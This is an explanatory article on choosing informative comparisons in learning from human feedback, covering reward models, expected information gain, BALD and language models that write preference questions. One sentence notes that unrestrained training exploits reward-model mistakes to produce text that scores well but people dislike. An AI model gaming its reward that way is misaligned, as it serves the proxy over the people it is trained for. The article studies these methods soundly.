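# Language models as question writers and preference predictors in learning from human feedback

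## Learning from human comparisons, and why the choice of comparison matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether an answer is helpful, clear or polite. It became widely known through ChatGPT and remains a common late stage in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of responses and fit another model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

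Each human comparison takes seconds or minutes and costs money, and one training run may use hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get more out of each comparison, and several use language models to write the questions, predict the answers, or draft reasons meant to help people judge consistently.

### From a choice to a score

A comparison, also called a query, usually consists of a prompt and two candidate responses. A person, called the rater, reads both responses and marks the better one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write each record as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and Z is 1 if the rater prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. Many interfaces collect finer ratings, such as a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers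 mostly keep only the direction of the preference for training. The preferred response can still be wrong, because the rater may have had to choose between two wrong answers.

Developers ask for comparisons because people can say which of two things is better more easily and reliably than they can score each one, as Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Picking the better answer is also far less work than writing a good one.

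The reward model turns these choices into scores. It is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response, in place of a next word. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

P(rater chooses A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

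The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. A gap of 0 gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 103 and 102.

Developers fit the reward model by making the choices people made as probable as possible. For each labelled comparison, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose. Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Each label pushes on the score gap with a strength proportional to 1 − P, so choosing B pushes with a strength of 0.73 and choosing A with 0.27. If the gap were three points, choosing A would push with a strength of only 0.05. One reason the choice of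 comparisons matters is that a label hardly changes the reward model when it confirms what the model already predicts with confidence.

The last step is to train the language model on the scores. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts x and the responses y that the language model π produces. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and λ sets the price of drifting. Developers need that penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for people, and unrestrained training tends to exploit its mistakes, producing text that scores well and that people do not like. A popular alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model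 on the comparisons directly. It needs the comparisons just the same.

### Why human labels are scarce

Estimates of the cost of one human label vary by a factor of about a hundred. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts it at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, using fewer than 20 trained annotators who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55, dividing the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid its crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it produced. Lambert gives the going rate in 2026 as $1 or higher, and sometimes more than $10 per prompt. By comparison, *Human or Synthetic?* puts the cost of a pair that a model both writes and labels at one or two cents.

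Difficulty probably explains a good part of the spread. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared long answers to deliberately hard questions and took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to make a simple choice between two responses. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons would take one person more than 1,160 hours, or 29 weeks of full-time work. Questions in medicine and other specialist fields need experts, who are scarcer and more expensive.

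Labels also become less useful as training changes the model. Each model has its own writing habits, so labels work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. Lambert describes a typical data vendor contract as costing around $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks, with the buyer expecting to discard more of the early batches than the late ones. A developer who finds out in month three that half the comparisons were redundant cannot simply collect better ones for the same model, because it will have changed by then.

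### Choosing what to ask

The simplest way to collect comparisons is to sample two responses to a prompt at random and ask a person which is better. In active learning, the learner instead uses what it has learned so far to choose which examples people label next. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates the possible gain with a toy problem in which a simple classifier had to separate 400 points from two clusters. The classifier reached 70% accuracy with 30 labels on randomly chosen points, and 90% with 30 labels on points close to its current dividing line. The gain was smaller on real text. In sorting posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy was 73% with 30 random labels and 81% with 30 chosen ones.

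RLHF has used this idea from the start. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes how the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues used several predictors of human preference and asked people to judge the comparisons on which the predictors disagreed most.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives an example of a good and a bad comparison. The prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative in sentiment. A language model wrote sixteen responses, which make 120 possible pairs, and the researchers' method picked the pairs it rated least and most informative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Both give the same answer, so the reward model learns almost nothing about sentiment from a rater's choice between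 them. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice shows which reading of the remark people accept.

In pool-based active learning, the learner selects examples to be labelled from a fixed, unlabelled collection. In query synthesis, the learner makes up the examples itself, so it can ask about cases that no collection contains. Early attempts at synthesis went badly when people had to do the labelling. Settles recounts that in 1992 Baum and Lang had a program generate images of handwritten characters for people to identify, but many of the images were hybrids that matched no real character. Settles expected synthetic text to have a similar problem and come out as gibberish.

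Modern language models have removed that obstacle because they can write readable questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to ask people about their tastes, basing each new question on the answers so far. For instance, it made up an article on fusion cuisine and asked whether the person would want to read it. A readable question can still reveal little about someone's preferences. RLHF systems often combine generating questions with selecting them from an existing set. The prompts come from a fixed collection, the language model writes a few new responses to each, and an algorithm selects a pair of those responses to compare.

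### Doubt that labels can remove

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that a rater will pick a given response because it lacks relevant training data or because the rater has no preference. Suppose a rater has to choose between a formal and a casual version of the same email, and the reward model's training data contains no choices that depended on tone. A few answers will show which tone the rater prefers, and perhaps move the prediction to 95% for the casual version. Now suppose the two emails differ only in ending with "Best wishes" or "Kind regards", and the rater does not care which. The rater will pick each about half the time, and the correct prediction will still be 50% after a thousand answers. The uncertainty about tone is called reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty, because more labels would remove it. Rater noise, as in the sign-off example, is the variation in answers that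 remains even when the rater's preferences are fully known.

A group of reward models can separate the two cases, which a single probability cannot. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, such ensembles are the predominant tool. Developers train several reward models, or several small output layers on one shared model, from different random starting points and measure how far their outputs spread. On tone, half of the ensemble might give the casual email 95% and the other half 5%, so the average is 50% and the variance is about 0.2. On the sign-off, every member gives 50%, so the variance is zero. Asking about tone will show which half is right, while asking about the sign-off will show nothing. Expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty from an answer, quantifies this difference. The spread is only an estimate, though, because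 members that share most of their parameters can agree on the same mistake.

This gives a rough rule for spending a data budget, which *JUCAL* (2026) states in general terms. Collecting more labels is promising when most of the uncertainty is reducible, but when most of it comes from noise, recording more about each example may help more. For preferences, that could mean recording who the rater is or what the response is for.

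However, some reducible uncertainty is not worth reducing. Zhao and Jun consider a learner that only needs to predict winners. If the score gap between two responses is between 1 and 5, the range is wide, but every value in it favours the same response. A gap between −0.3 and 0.4 is known much more precisely, but either response could win, so the label should go to that pair. A developer who also needs accurate scores would weigh the two pairs differently.

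Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, and they model a careless rater as one who sometimes chooses at random. If people who read carefully would choose A 90% of the time, and a rater reads carefully for 80% of comparisons, that rater chooses A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Random choices weaken the measured preference without reversing it, so extra labels can make up for them. Honest raters also disagree with each other. Two researchers on Banerjee and colleagues' team labelled the same 50 pairs for each of two tasks, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but 60% is not far above the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

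In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was biased in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels from the same raters does not average out this kind of noise, and a reward model fitted to those labels will learn the bias as though it were a preference.

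### The loop

Put together, these pieces form a cycle:

1. Propose candidates. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, or writes whole new questions.
2. Estimate what an answer to each candidate would teach, using the reducible uncertainty of the current reward model.
3. Predict the answer. A preference predictor, which can be the reward model or a separate language model, outputs the response that a person would choose, often with a probability.
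4. Accept the prediction as the label, or ask a person. This decision, made comparison by comparison, is routing.
5. Update the reward model on the new labels, and the language model on the new scores.
6. Repeat with the updated models.

Published systems tend to implement only part of this. The pipeline of Melikidze and colleagues generates responses, predicts their scores with upper and lower bounds, selects a pair, obtains a label and retrains the reward model. It has no routing step, so every selected pair goes to the annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, adds the choice of which rater to ask, since raters differ in reliability. The experiments also tend not to use human annotators. Melikidze and colleagues used a large language model, and Asghari and colleagues used a reward model trained on real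 human choices. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and they can show that one way of selecting comparisons beats another, but they are weaker evidence about how the methods would perform with tired, inconsistent or opinionated people.

A language model can help at three steps of the cycle. It can write the queries in step 1 and predict the answers in step 3. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, similarly separates querying from annotation. In step 4, the model can write a justification, a stated reason for preferring one response, for the rater to check. Asghari and colleagues suggest this for when responses become too complex for people to compare unaided.

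The possible damage differs from one point to the next. A poor query wastes one label. A persuasive but mistaken justification can lead many raters to the same wrong choice, which raises their agreement while making the labels worse. An unchecked wrong prediction enters step 5 as if it were a person's choice, and the reward model trained on it then helps determine which comparisons people see in the next round.

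## Measuring how much an answer would teach

A learner that chooses its own comparisons needs to measure how much each answer would teach it. The standard measure is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for choosing scientific experiments. Here the experiment is a question to a rater, and the unknown quantity is the rater's preferences.

### Uncertainty before and after an answer

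The learner's belief is a list of hypotheses about the rater, with a probability p for each. Entropy measures how uncertain that belief is:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p.

The sum is over the hypotheses, and entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, to 0.14 bits at 98% and 2%, and to 0 when one hypothesis is certain.

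Write θ for the rater's preferences, q for the comparison and y for the answer. The expected information gain (EIG) of asking q is

EIG(q) = H[θ] − E_y( H[θ | y, q] ).

The first term is the learner's current uncertainty about the preferences. The second is the uncertainty that will remain after the answer, averaged over the answers the rater might give, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula needs this average because, as Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, nobody can calculate the gain from an answer until the rater has given it.

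Suppose a rater likes either short answers or detailed ones, and the learner thinks the two equally likely. Pair A sets a short answer against a detailed one. A rater who likes short answers picks the short one 90% of the time, and a rater who likes detail picks it 10% of the time. The belief starts with an entropy of 1 bit. If the rater picks the short answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(likes short | chose short) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

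and a 90:10 belief has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the rater picks the detailed answer, the belief becomes 10:90, which has the same entropy. So the expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Without rater noise, the answer would be worth the full bit. Real comparisons are probably worth less than 0.53 bits. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas et al., 2024) puts typical agreement between raters at 60% to 75%. If two raters share a preference and each follows it independently, 75% agreement means each follows it about 85% of the time, and 60% agreement means about 72%. Pair A would then be worth 0.40 bits at 75% agreement and 0.15 bits at 60%. These figures are a little low, because some disagreement comes from real differences in taste.

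### The same quantity from the answer's side

The first formula is hard to use on a real reward model, where θ stands for millions of parameters or more. The entropy of a belief over so many parameters is usually impossible to compute exactly. The learner would also have to update its belief for every possible answer to every candidate question, which means 240 updates to choose one question from the 120 pairs in the drinking-water example.

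Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, got around this by rearranging the formula:

EIG(q) = H[y | q] − E_θ( H[y | θ, q] ).

The information gain from a question is the entropy of the answer, which measures how hard the rater's choice is to predict, minus the entropy that would remain if the learner knew the rater's preferences. The second entropy is averaged over the learner's hypotheses about those preferences. Subtracting it removes rater noise and leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the preferences. The gain is high when the overall prediction is near 50% but the individual hypotheses make confident predictions that disagree. This method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

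*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows line by line why the two formulas agree, mainly using Bayes' rule. The first formula averages log₂( P(θ | y, q) / P(θ) ), where the ratio is the factor by which the answer multiplies the probability of the true hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, that ratio equals P(y | θ, q) / P(y | q), and averaging its logarithm gives the second formula. In pair A, suppose the rater likes short answers. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if they pick the short answer and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if they pick the detailed one. The average logarithm is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits, as before.

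The second formula is easy to compute because a comparison has only two answers. The learner samples several plausible reward models from its belief distribution and computes a choice probability from each. The result is the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy of the individual probabilities. Getting the plausible reward models takes more computation, so Melo and colleagues used an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model.

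Two more pairs show the effect of the second term. Pair B is two paraphrases of the same answer, and a rater of any taste picks each paraphrase 50% of the time. Pair C is a good answer and a garbled text, and every rater picks the good answer 98% of the time.

| Pair | P(first response), rater likes short | P(first response), rater likes detail | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once preferences are known | Expected gain |
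|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short or detailed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B: two paraphrases | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C: good or garbled | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

### Why the most unpredictable answer is a poor choice

A simpler rule is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict, which uses only the first term of the second formula. This rule correctly avoids pair C, but it ranks A and B equally because both have 1 bit of answer entropy.

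Choosing the question with the highest answer entropy does worse after the first answer. Suppose the rater chose the short answer in pair A, so the learner is now 90% sure that they like short answers. On another pair of the same kind, the predicted chance of "short" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the answer entropy is 0.68 bits. Pair B still has 1 bit, so the rule now chooses the paraphrases. It will keep choosing them, because their unpredictability is all rater noise, which more questions won't reduce. The expected information gain is 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits for the second question of type A and still 0 for pair B.

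Houlsby and colleagues trace the rule to problems in which every measurement is equally noisy. In those problems the second term is the same for every question, so dropping it doesn't change which question is chosen. In classification, some cases are much noisier than others, and learners that used the rule repeatedly chose the noisy ones.

The rule is also correct when preferences fully determine the answer, which makes the second term zero. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) assumes this for a shopping assistant that asks yes/no questions to find which of ten products a customer wants. The assumption is reasonable for a question about whether a bottle of hair oil is unscented, but much less so for questions of taste. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), whose *BED-LLM* system uses a language model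 to write the questions, give the example of asking about someone's favourite ice cream to learn which films they like. The answer is hard to predict but gives no information about films. Choudhury and colleagues also note that dropping the second term saves no computation, because both terms use the same probabilities.

Research on robots ran into the same problem. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) examined a popular method called volume removal, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible with each question. With two options, this means picking the question whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50. To learn how fast a robot arm should move, on a scale from 0 to 10 metres per second, the method would ask people to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The paper proved that asking people to compare two identical movements gets the best possible score under volume removal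 and the worst possible score under information gain. The paper argues that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stopped early, at a more useful one.

They then tested both methods on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 using a physical robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The study was small and concerned movements rather than text.

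### Cheaper substitutes

One substitute is the variance of the predicted choice probability across an ensemble, which distinguished the two email examples. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) call choosing the pair with the highest variance infomax, and Asghari and colleagues later used it with an ensemble of 100. With the two hypotheses as the members, the variance is 0.4² = 0.16 on pair A and 0 on pairs B and C. This ranking matches that of information gain, and the paraphrases score 0.

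The variance doesn't reflect where on the probability scale the members disagree. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.01, and so do predictions of 0.99 and 0.79. But the expected information gain is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 bits for the second, so an answer would teach three times as much in the second case. This is because a rater's choice is strong evidence against a hypothesis that gave it almost no probability.

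The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also lists the variance of the score gap, which is calculated without converting scores to probabilities. This measure can be even more misleading. If one member estimates the gap at 4 and another at 8, the variance is 4, but both predict the same winner with near certainty (98% and 99.97%), and the expected gain is under 0.01 bits. If they estimate the gap at −1 and 1, the variance is 1 and the expected gain is 0.16 bits.

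Another approach uses confidence bounds. The learner estimates a value μ and an uncertainty σ for each response, which give an upper bound of μ + βσ and a lower bound of μ − βσ, where β sets the width of the band. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) defines the value as the chance that a response beats one picked at random. Its rule chooses the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses. The rater then compares the response with the highest upper bound to a random one.

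Under this rule, the learner's shortfall on its worst prompt provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T comparisons, so four times as many comparisons cut it in half. The proof assumes that similar responses have similar values, and it does not carry over directly to language models. Mehta and colleagues note that a random string of words is obviously worse than any real answer, so comparing against one teaches nothing. Their version for language models also uses a rougher estimate of uncertainty, obtained by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the output changes.

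Bounds on individual scores don't show how two scores move together. Suppose a response in the style the rater likes scores 1.1 and one in the other style scores −1.1, which gives the 90% in pair A. Two paraphrases of a short answer then each score either 1.1 or −1.1, so both have wide bands, but the gap between their scores is zero under both hypotheses. A learner that paired the two most uncertain responses could therefore ask about pair B.

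However, unlike information gain, the upper bound steers questions towards responses that might be the best. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax can use labels to refine the score of a response that earlier answers have shown to be poor. A rater's choice between a rude reply and an off-topic one may reveal a lot about the rater but be of little use to a developer who wants neither. One remedy is to change what θ stands for. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that a learner can compute expected information gain about almost any quantity, including which option is best.

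The scores that take the least computation use disagreement among samples from the language model. *CoAct* (2026) describes one by Muldrew and colleagues. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, and the prompts with the most varied responses go to raters. This needs no ensemble of reward models, but it measures the model's uncertainty about what to write, not uncertainty about what the rater prefers. If the prompt asks for a cat's name, the samples may all differ even though the rater has no preference among them. If the model always gives long answers, the samples agree, so the score is low and training never gets the feedback that the rater prefers short answers.

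Muldrew and colleagues also proposed choosing the pairs whose predicted winner is least certain, which is the answer-entropy rule. Their combined version filters prompts by how varied the responses are and then picks the least certain pairs. A choice between two cat names would pass both tests, even though the answer would teach the model little.

### What a hard question costs

Information gain already favours easy questions to some extent, because a noisy answer raises the second term. But it relies on a model of how noisy the rater will be. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that noise depends only on the score gap, so it doesn't account for how exhausting two long technical answers can be to compare, even when the gap is large.

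If the rater in pair A guesses at random half the time, the 90% and 10% become 70% and 30%, and the true gain is 0.12 bits. A learner that does not account for this will calculate a gain of 0.53 bits and update too far on the answer, moving to 90% when 70% is right.

Simpler questions or a better model of the rater can reduce the problem. Handa and colleagues described each option with only two of ten possible features, after early tests of how much mental effort people could manage. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study of robots that learn from comparisons, adds a number to its model of the rater for each feature in each question, to represent how much that feature influences the rater's choice.

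Each question also takes up the rater's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty c(q) from the expected gain and stop asking when even the best question has a negative value. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 bits per comparison. The first question of type A has a value of 0.53 − 0.3 = 0.23, so the learner asks it. The second has a value of 0.21 − 0.3 = −0.09, so the learner stops. The difficulty is deciding how many bits a minute of a rater's time is worth.

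### One question at a time

All of these scores rate each question by itself, which causes problems when the learner asks many at once. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that BALD was meant for choosing one example and then retraining immediately. Retraining a large network is slow, so in practice people take a whole batch of the top-scoring examples. Ten pairs like A, on ten different prompts, would each score 0.53 bits, for a total of 5.3, but the learner had only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the total counts some information more than once. Melo and colleagues found that choosing by uncertainty alone picked redundant comparisons, and they added a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen.

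Even with retraining after every answer, choosing the best next question does not always give the best series of questions. Suppose the learner is evenly split on a rater's taste in length and in tone, at 1 bit each, and a little surer about humour and formatting, at 0.9 bits each. It can ask two questions from a list of three, and the rater answers without noise:

- Question 1 reveals taste in length and humour (1.9 bits).
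- Question 2 reveals taste in tone and formatting (1.9 bits).
- Question 3 reveals taste in length and tone (2 bits).

A learner that picks the best next question starts with question 3. Either of the others then adds only 0.9 bits, for a total of 2.9 bits, whereas questions 1 and 2 together would have given 3.8 bits.

Finding the best set of questions is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the list grows. Choosing questions one at a time loses only a limited amount of information, because each extra question adds less when the learner already knows more. Bıyık and colleagues showed that this approach gets at least 63% of the information in the best series of the same length, and at least 95% of it if it can ask three times as many questions. The result assumes that the list of questions is finite and that the learner computes each question's information gain exactly.

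*Step-DAD* (2025) belongs to a line of work that tries to avoid the loss by training a policy, a rule that maps the answers so far to the next question, to do well over the whole series. For RLHF, redundancy within batches is probably the bigger problem, because raters label thousands of comparisons between training rounds.

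## Language models that write the questions

Expected information gain can only rank existing questions, so some methods use a language model to write them. These methods differ mainly in how much they calculate before asking. Some only prompt the model to ask something informative. Others keep a running estimate of what the person likes and score each draft question before asking it.

In most of this research, a model learns one person's tastes in a short conversation and then predicts that person's later choices. RLHF usually pools comparisons from many raters, so the results apply only partly, but developers of reward models also have to decide what to ask next.

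### Prompting alone

Li and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation (GATE). The prompt describes what the model should find out, such as which online articles a person likes, and lists the questions and answers so far. It then tells the model to write the most informative next question, on something new, in short and plain language. GATE calculates nothing at this stage, so the quality of the question depends on the model's own judgement. They tried three types of question:

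- **Made-up examples.** The model invents a case for the person to judge, such as whether it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread if you are starving and the bread would otherwise go to waste.
- **Yes-or-no questions**, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness.
- **Open-ended questions**, such as what the person's hobbies are and why they enjoy them.

The preregistered study had 388 participants and used GPT-4 to ask the questions and interpret the answers. Each participant spent five minutes with one method on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or what a valid email address looks like. Participants then judged test cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the transcript. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's answer. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the participant said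 no, the score was 0.2. The researchers measured how much this score rose with each minute of conversation, which favored methods that learned quickly.

For comparison, other participants wrote a description of their own preferences. In the article test, two more groups labelled existing headlines. The system chose these at random for one group and in turn from 15 clusters of similar articles for the other.

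Results varied by subject:

- **Articles.** All three types of question improved significantly on having no information about the person. They also beat labelling headlines, and open-ended questions did especially well.
- **Stealing bread.** All three types again beat no information, but the study was too small to show that they beat written descriptions.
- **Email addresses.** Only the made-up examples significantly beat no information. The participants' own descriptions made predictions slightly worse than having none. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

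Yes-or-no questions scored higher than written descriptions on all three subjects, although the difference on bread was not significant.

People's descriptions of their preferences seem to leave out more than they realise. Participants who wrote about their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 on average on a seven-point scale, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. A question can bring up a case that the person would not have thought to mention. People also found answering yes-or-no questions or judging examples less mentally demanding than writing a description.

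Each group had only 19 to 31 people, all from the United States. Because GPT-4 also made the predictions, the scores depend on both the quality of the questions and GPT-4's skill at interpreting the answers. Much stronger models have since replaced the 2023 version, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Adding a model of the person

With GATE, the only record of a person's preferences is the transcript. Handa and colleagues kept a separate record in their 2024 system OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language). A small Bayesian model holds a weight for each feature of an article, and GPT-4 handles the language. OPEN has six steps:

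1. **Features.** GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. **Starting belief.** GPT-4 ranks the features by importance. The belief about each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, and the curves get narrower down the ranking, in proportion to 1.2 − 0.12i for feature i. OPEN therefore starts with no view on whether the person likes science, but it allows high-ranked features to matter more.
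3. **Question.** Each option combines two features, which gives 45 possible options and 990 pairs of different options. The Bayesian model picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.
4. **Wording.** GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
5. **Update.** The Bayesian model revises the weights after the person chooses.
6. **Prediction.** GPT-4 describes new articles in terms of the ten features, and the Bayesian model predicts which of two articles the person would choose.

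The exact update is too hard to compute, so OPEN keeps a collection of "personas", each a complete set of ten weights that the person might have. After each answer, OPEN counts each persona in proportion to the probability of that answer under the Bradley–Terry model with that persona's weights. If one persona's weights put option A two points above option B, and another's put B two points above A, the probabilities of picking A are 88% and 12%. If the person picks A, the first persona counts about seven times as much as the second. OPEN then fits a bell curve to the reweighted personas and draws new ones from it.

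In the study, about 40 people per condition (39 to 48) answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. The score was the gain in prediction accuracy over time. When the Bayesian model made the predictions, questions it selected by information gain worked better than pairwise questions generated by GPT-4. Given answers to the same OPEN questions, the Bayesian model also predicted choices more accurately than GPT-4 did from the transcript. Both selecting questions by information gain and keeping an explicit record of preferences therefore helped. Wording also mattered, because OPEN learned significantly less when people had to work out the options from raw lists of features, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

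Participants also ranked the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly compared with the numerical weights that OPEN had learned. Ranking science above politics, for example, doesn't determine whether someone would prefer a science article to one that covers politics and food.

This structure fixes the feature list at the start, so if a person cares mostly about whether an article is funny and humour is not on the list, no number of questions will reveal that preference. Handa and colleagues tested only news articles. A current model would probably write a better list than GPT-4 did in 2024.

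### Scoring the model's drafts

Another design has the language model draft several questions, then chooses among them by calculation. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did this in 2023 with the shopping assistant that looks for the one product out of ten that a customer wants. GPT-4 drafted eight yes-or-no questions and judged which products were consistent with each answer. The algorithm then asked the question that would, on average, leave the least uncertainty about which product the customer wanted, measured as entropy.

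In 150 shopping tasks, with GPT-4 also playing the customer, this method did better after three questions than two prompting methods did after four. Three yes-or-no answers can sort ten products into at most eight groups, so even a system that asked perfect questions would find the right product only 80% of the time, and a fourth answer would add little. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) also tested a more general system on web shopping. That system, too, chose more informative questions and was more likely to find the preferred product.

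A shopping assistant starts with the full list of possibilities. BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues, has the language model produce the possibilities as well. Their main test is 20 Questions, the game in which a player has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify something. Suppose the player already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century. BED-LLM then takes five steps:

1. **Sample hypotheses.** The model lists about 15 varied candidates, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley.
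2. **Discard contradictions.** The model estimates how likely each earlier answer would be if a given candidate were the target. If any of these probabilities is below 0.2, the candidate goes. The rest get equal probability, and those that remain consistent stay on the list for the next turn.
3. **Propose questions.** The model drafts 15 questions meant to split the remaining candidates roughly in half.
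4. **Score them.** The model estimates the probability of each answer for each candidate, and these numbers give the expected information gain.
5. **Ask the best one** and add the answer to the history.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the scoring with made-up numbers. "Is this person European?" has an expected gain of 0.80 bits, but "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has only 0.01, because someone who knows that the target is Obama still doesn't know which he prefers.

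BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting in tests of six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 assorted things. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 45% to 93% on animals, while that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10% to 26% on things.

They also changed one part of BED-LLM at a time. The table shows the average success rate over the 18 combinations of model and target set in their main results. In those results, the gain over plain prompting is slightly larger, at about 40 points. The last column is the time Qwen2.5-72B took to play all 100 animal games.

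| Version | What is different | Average success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BED-LLM | – | 71% | 2 h 29 min |
| Answer entropy only | Ignores how unpredictable the answer is once the target is known | 58% | 2 h 46 min |
| Entropy over hypotheses | Measures uncertainty about the target directly, not about the answer | 42% | 41 h 14 min |
| No calculated score | The model picks the draft that it judges most informative | 39% | 45 min |
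| No filter | Keeps hypotheses that contradict earlier answers | 27% | 3 h 11 min |
| Plain prompting | The model writes one question and asks it | 30% | 26 min |

Removing the filter hurt BED-LLM the most, leaving it slightly worse than plain prompting. Information gain is only as good as the hypotheses it uses, and a question that evenly splits a list of impossible targets reveals little about the real one. The version without a calculated score had the same hypotheses and draft questions as the full version, but the model could not reliably pick the best question by reading them.

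The film-preference test is closer to the kind of judgement that RLHF collects. Choudhury and colleagues had a language model turn the ratings of 200 real users of a film website into paragraphs, each describing one user's tastes. A model then played each user. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions, always with "none of the above" as an option, and after each answer recommended ten films, which the model playing the user rated from 1 to 5.

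BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from plain prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in 20 Questions. One likely reason is that descriptions of taste overlap. Fans of slow dramas and fans of historical films might give the same answer to most questions, whereas an animal either swims or doesn't. The answer-entropy version did no better than plain prompting, as expected when answers are noisy. BED-LLM helped most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. Models supplied both the answers and the ratings, so the test shows only that BED-LLM can recover a written profile.

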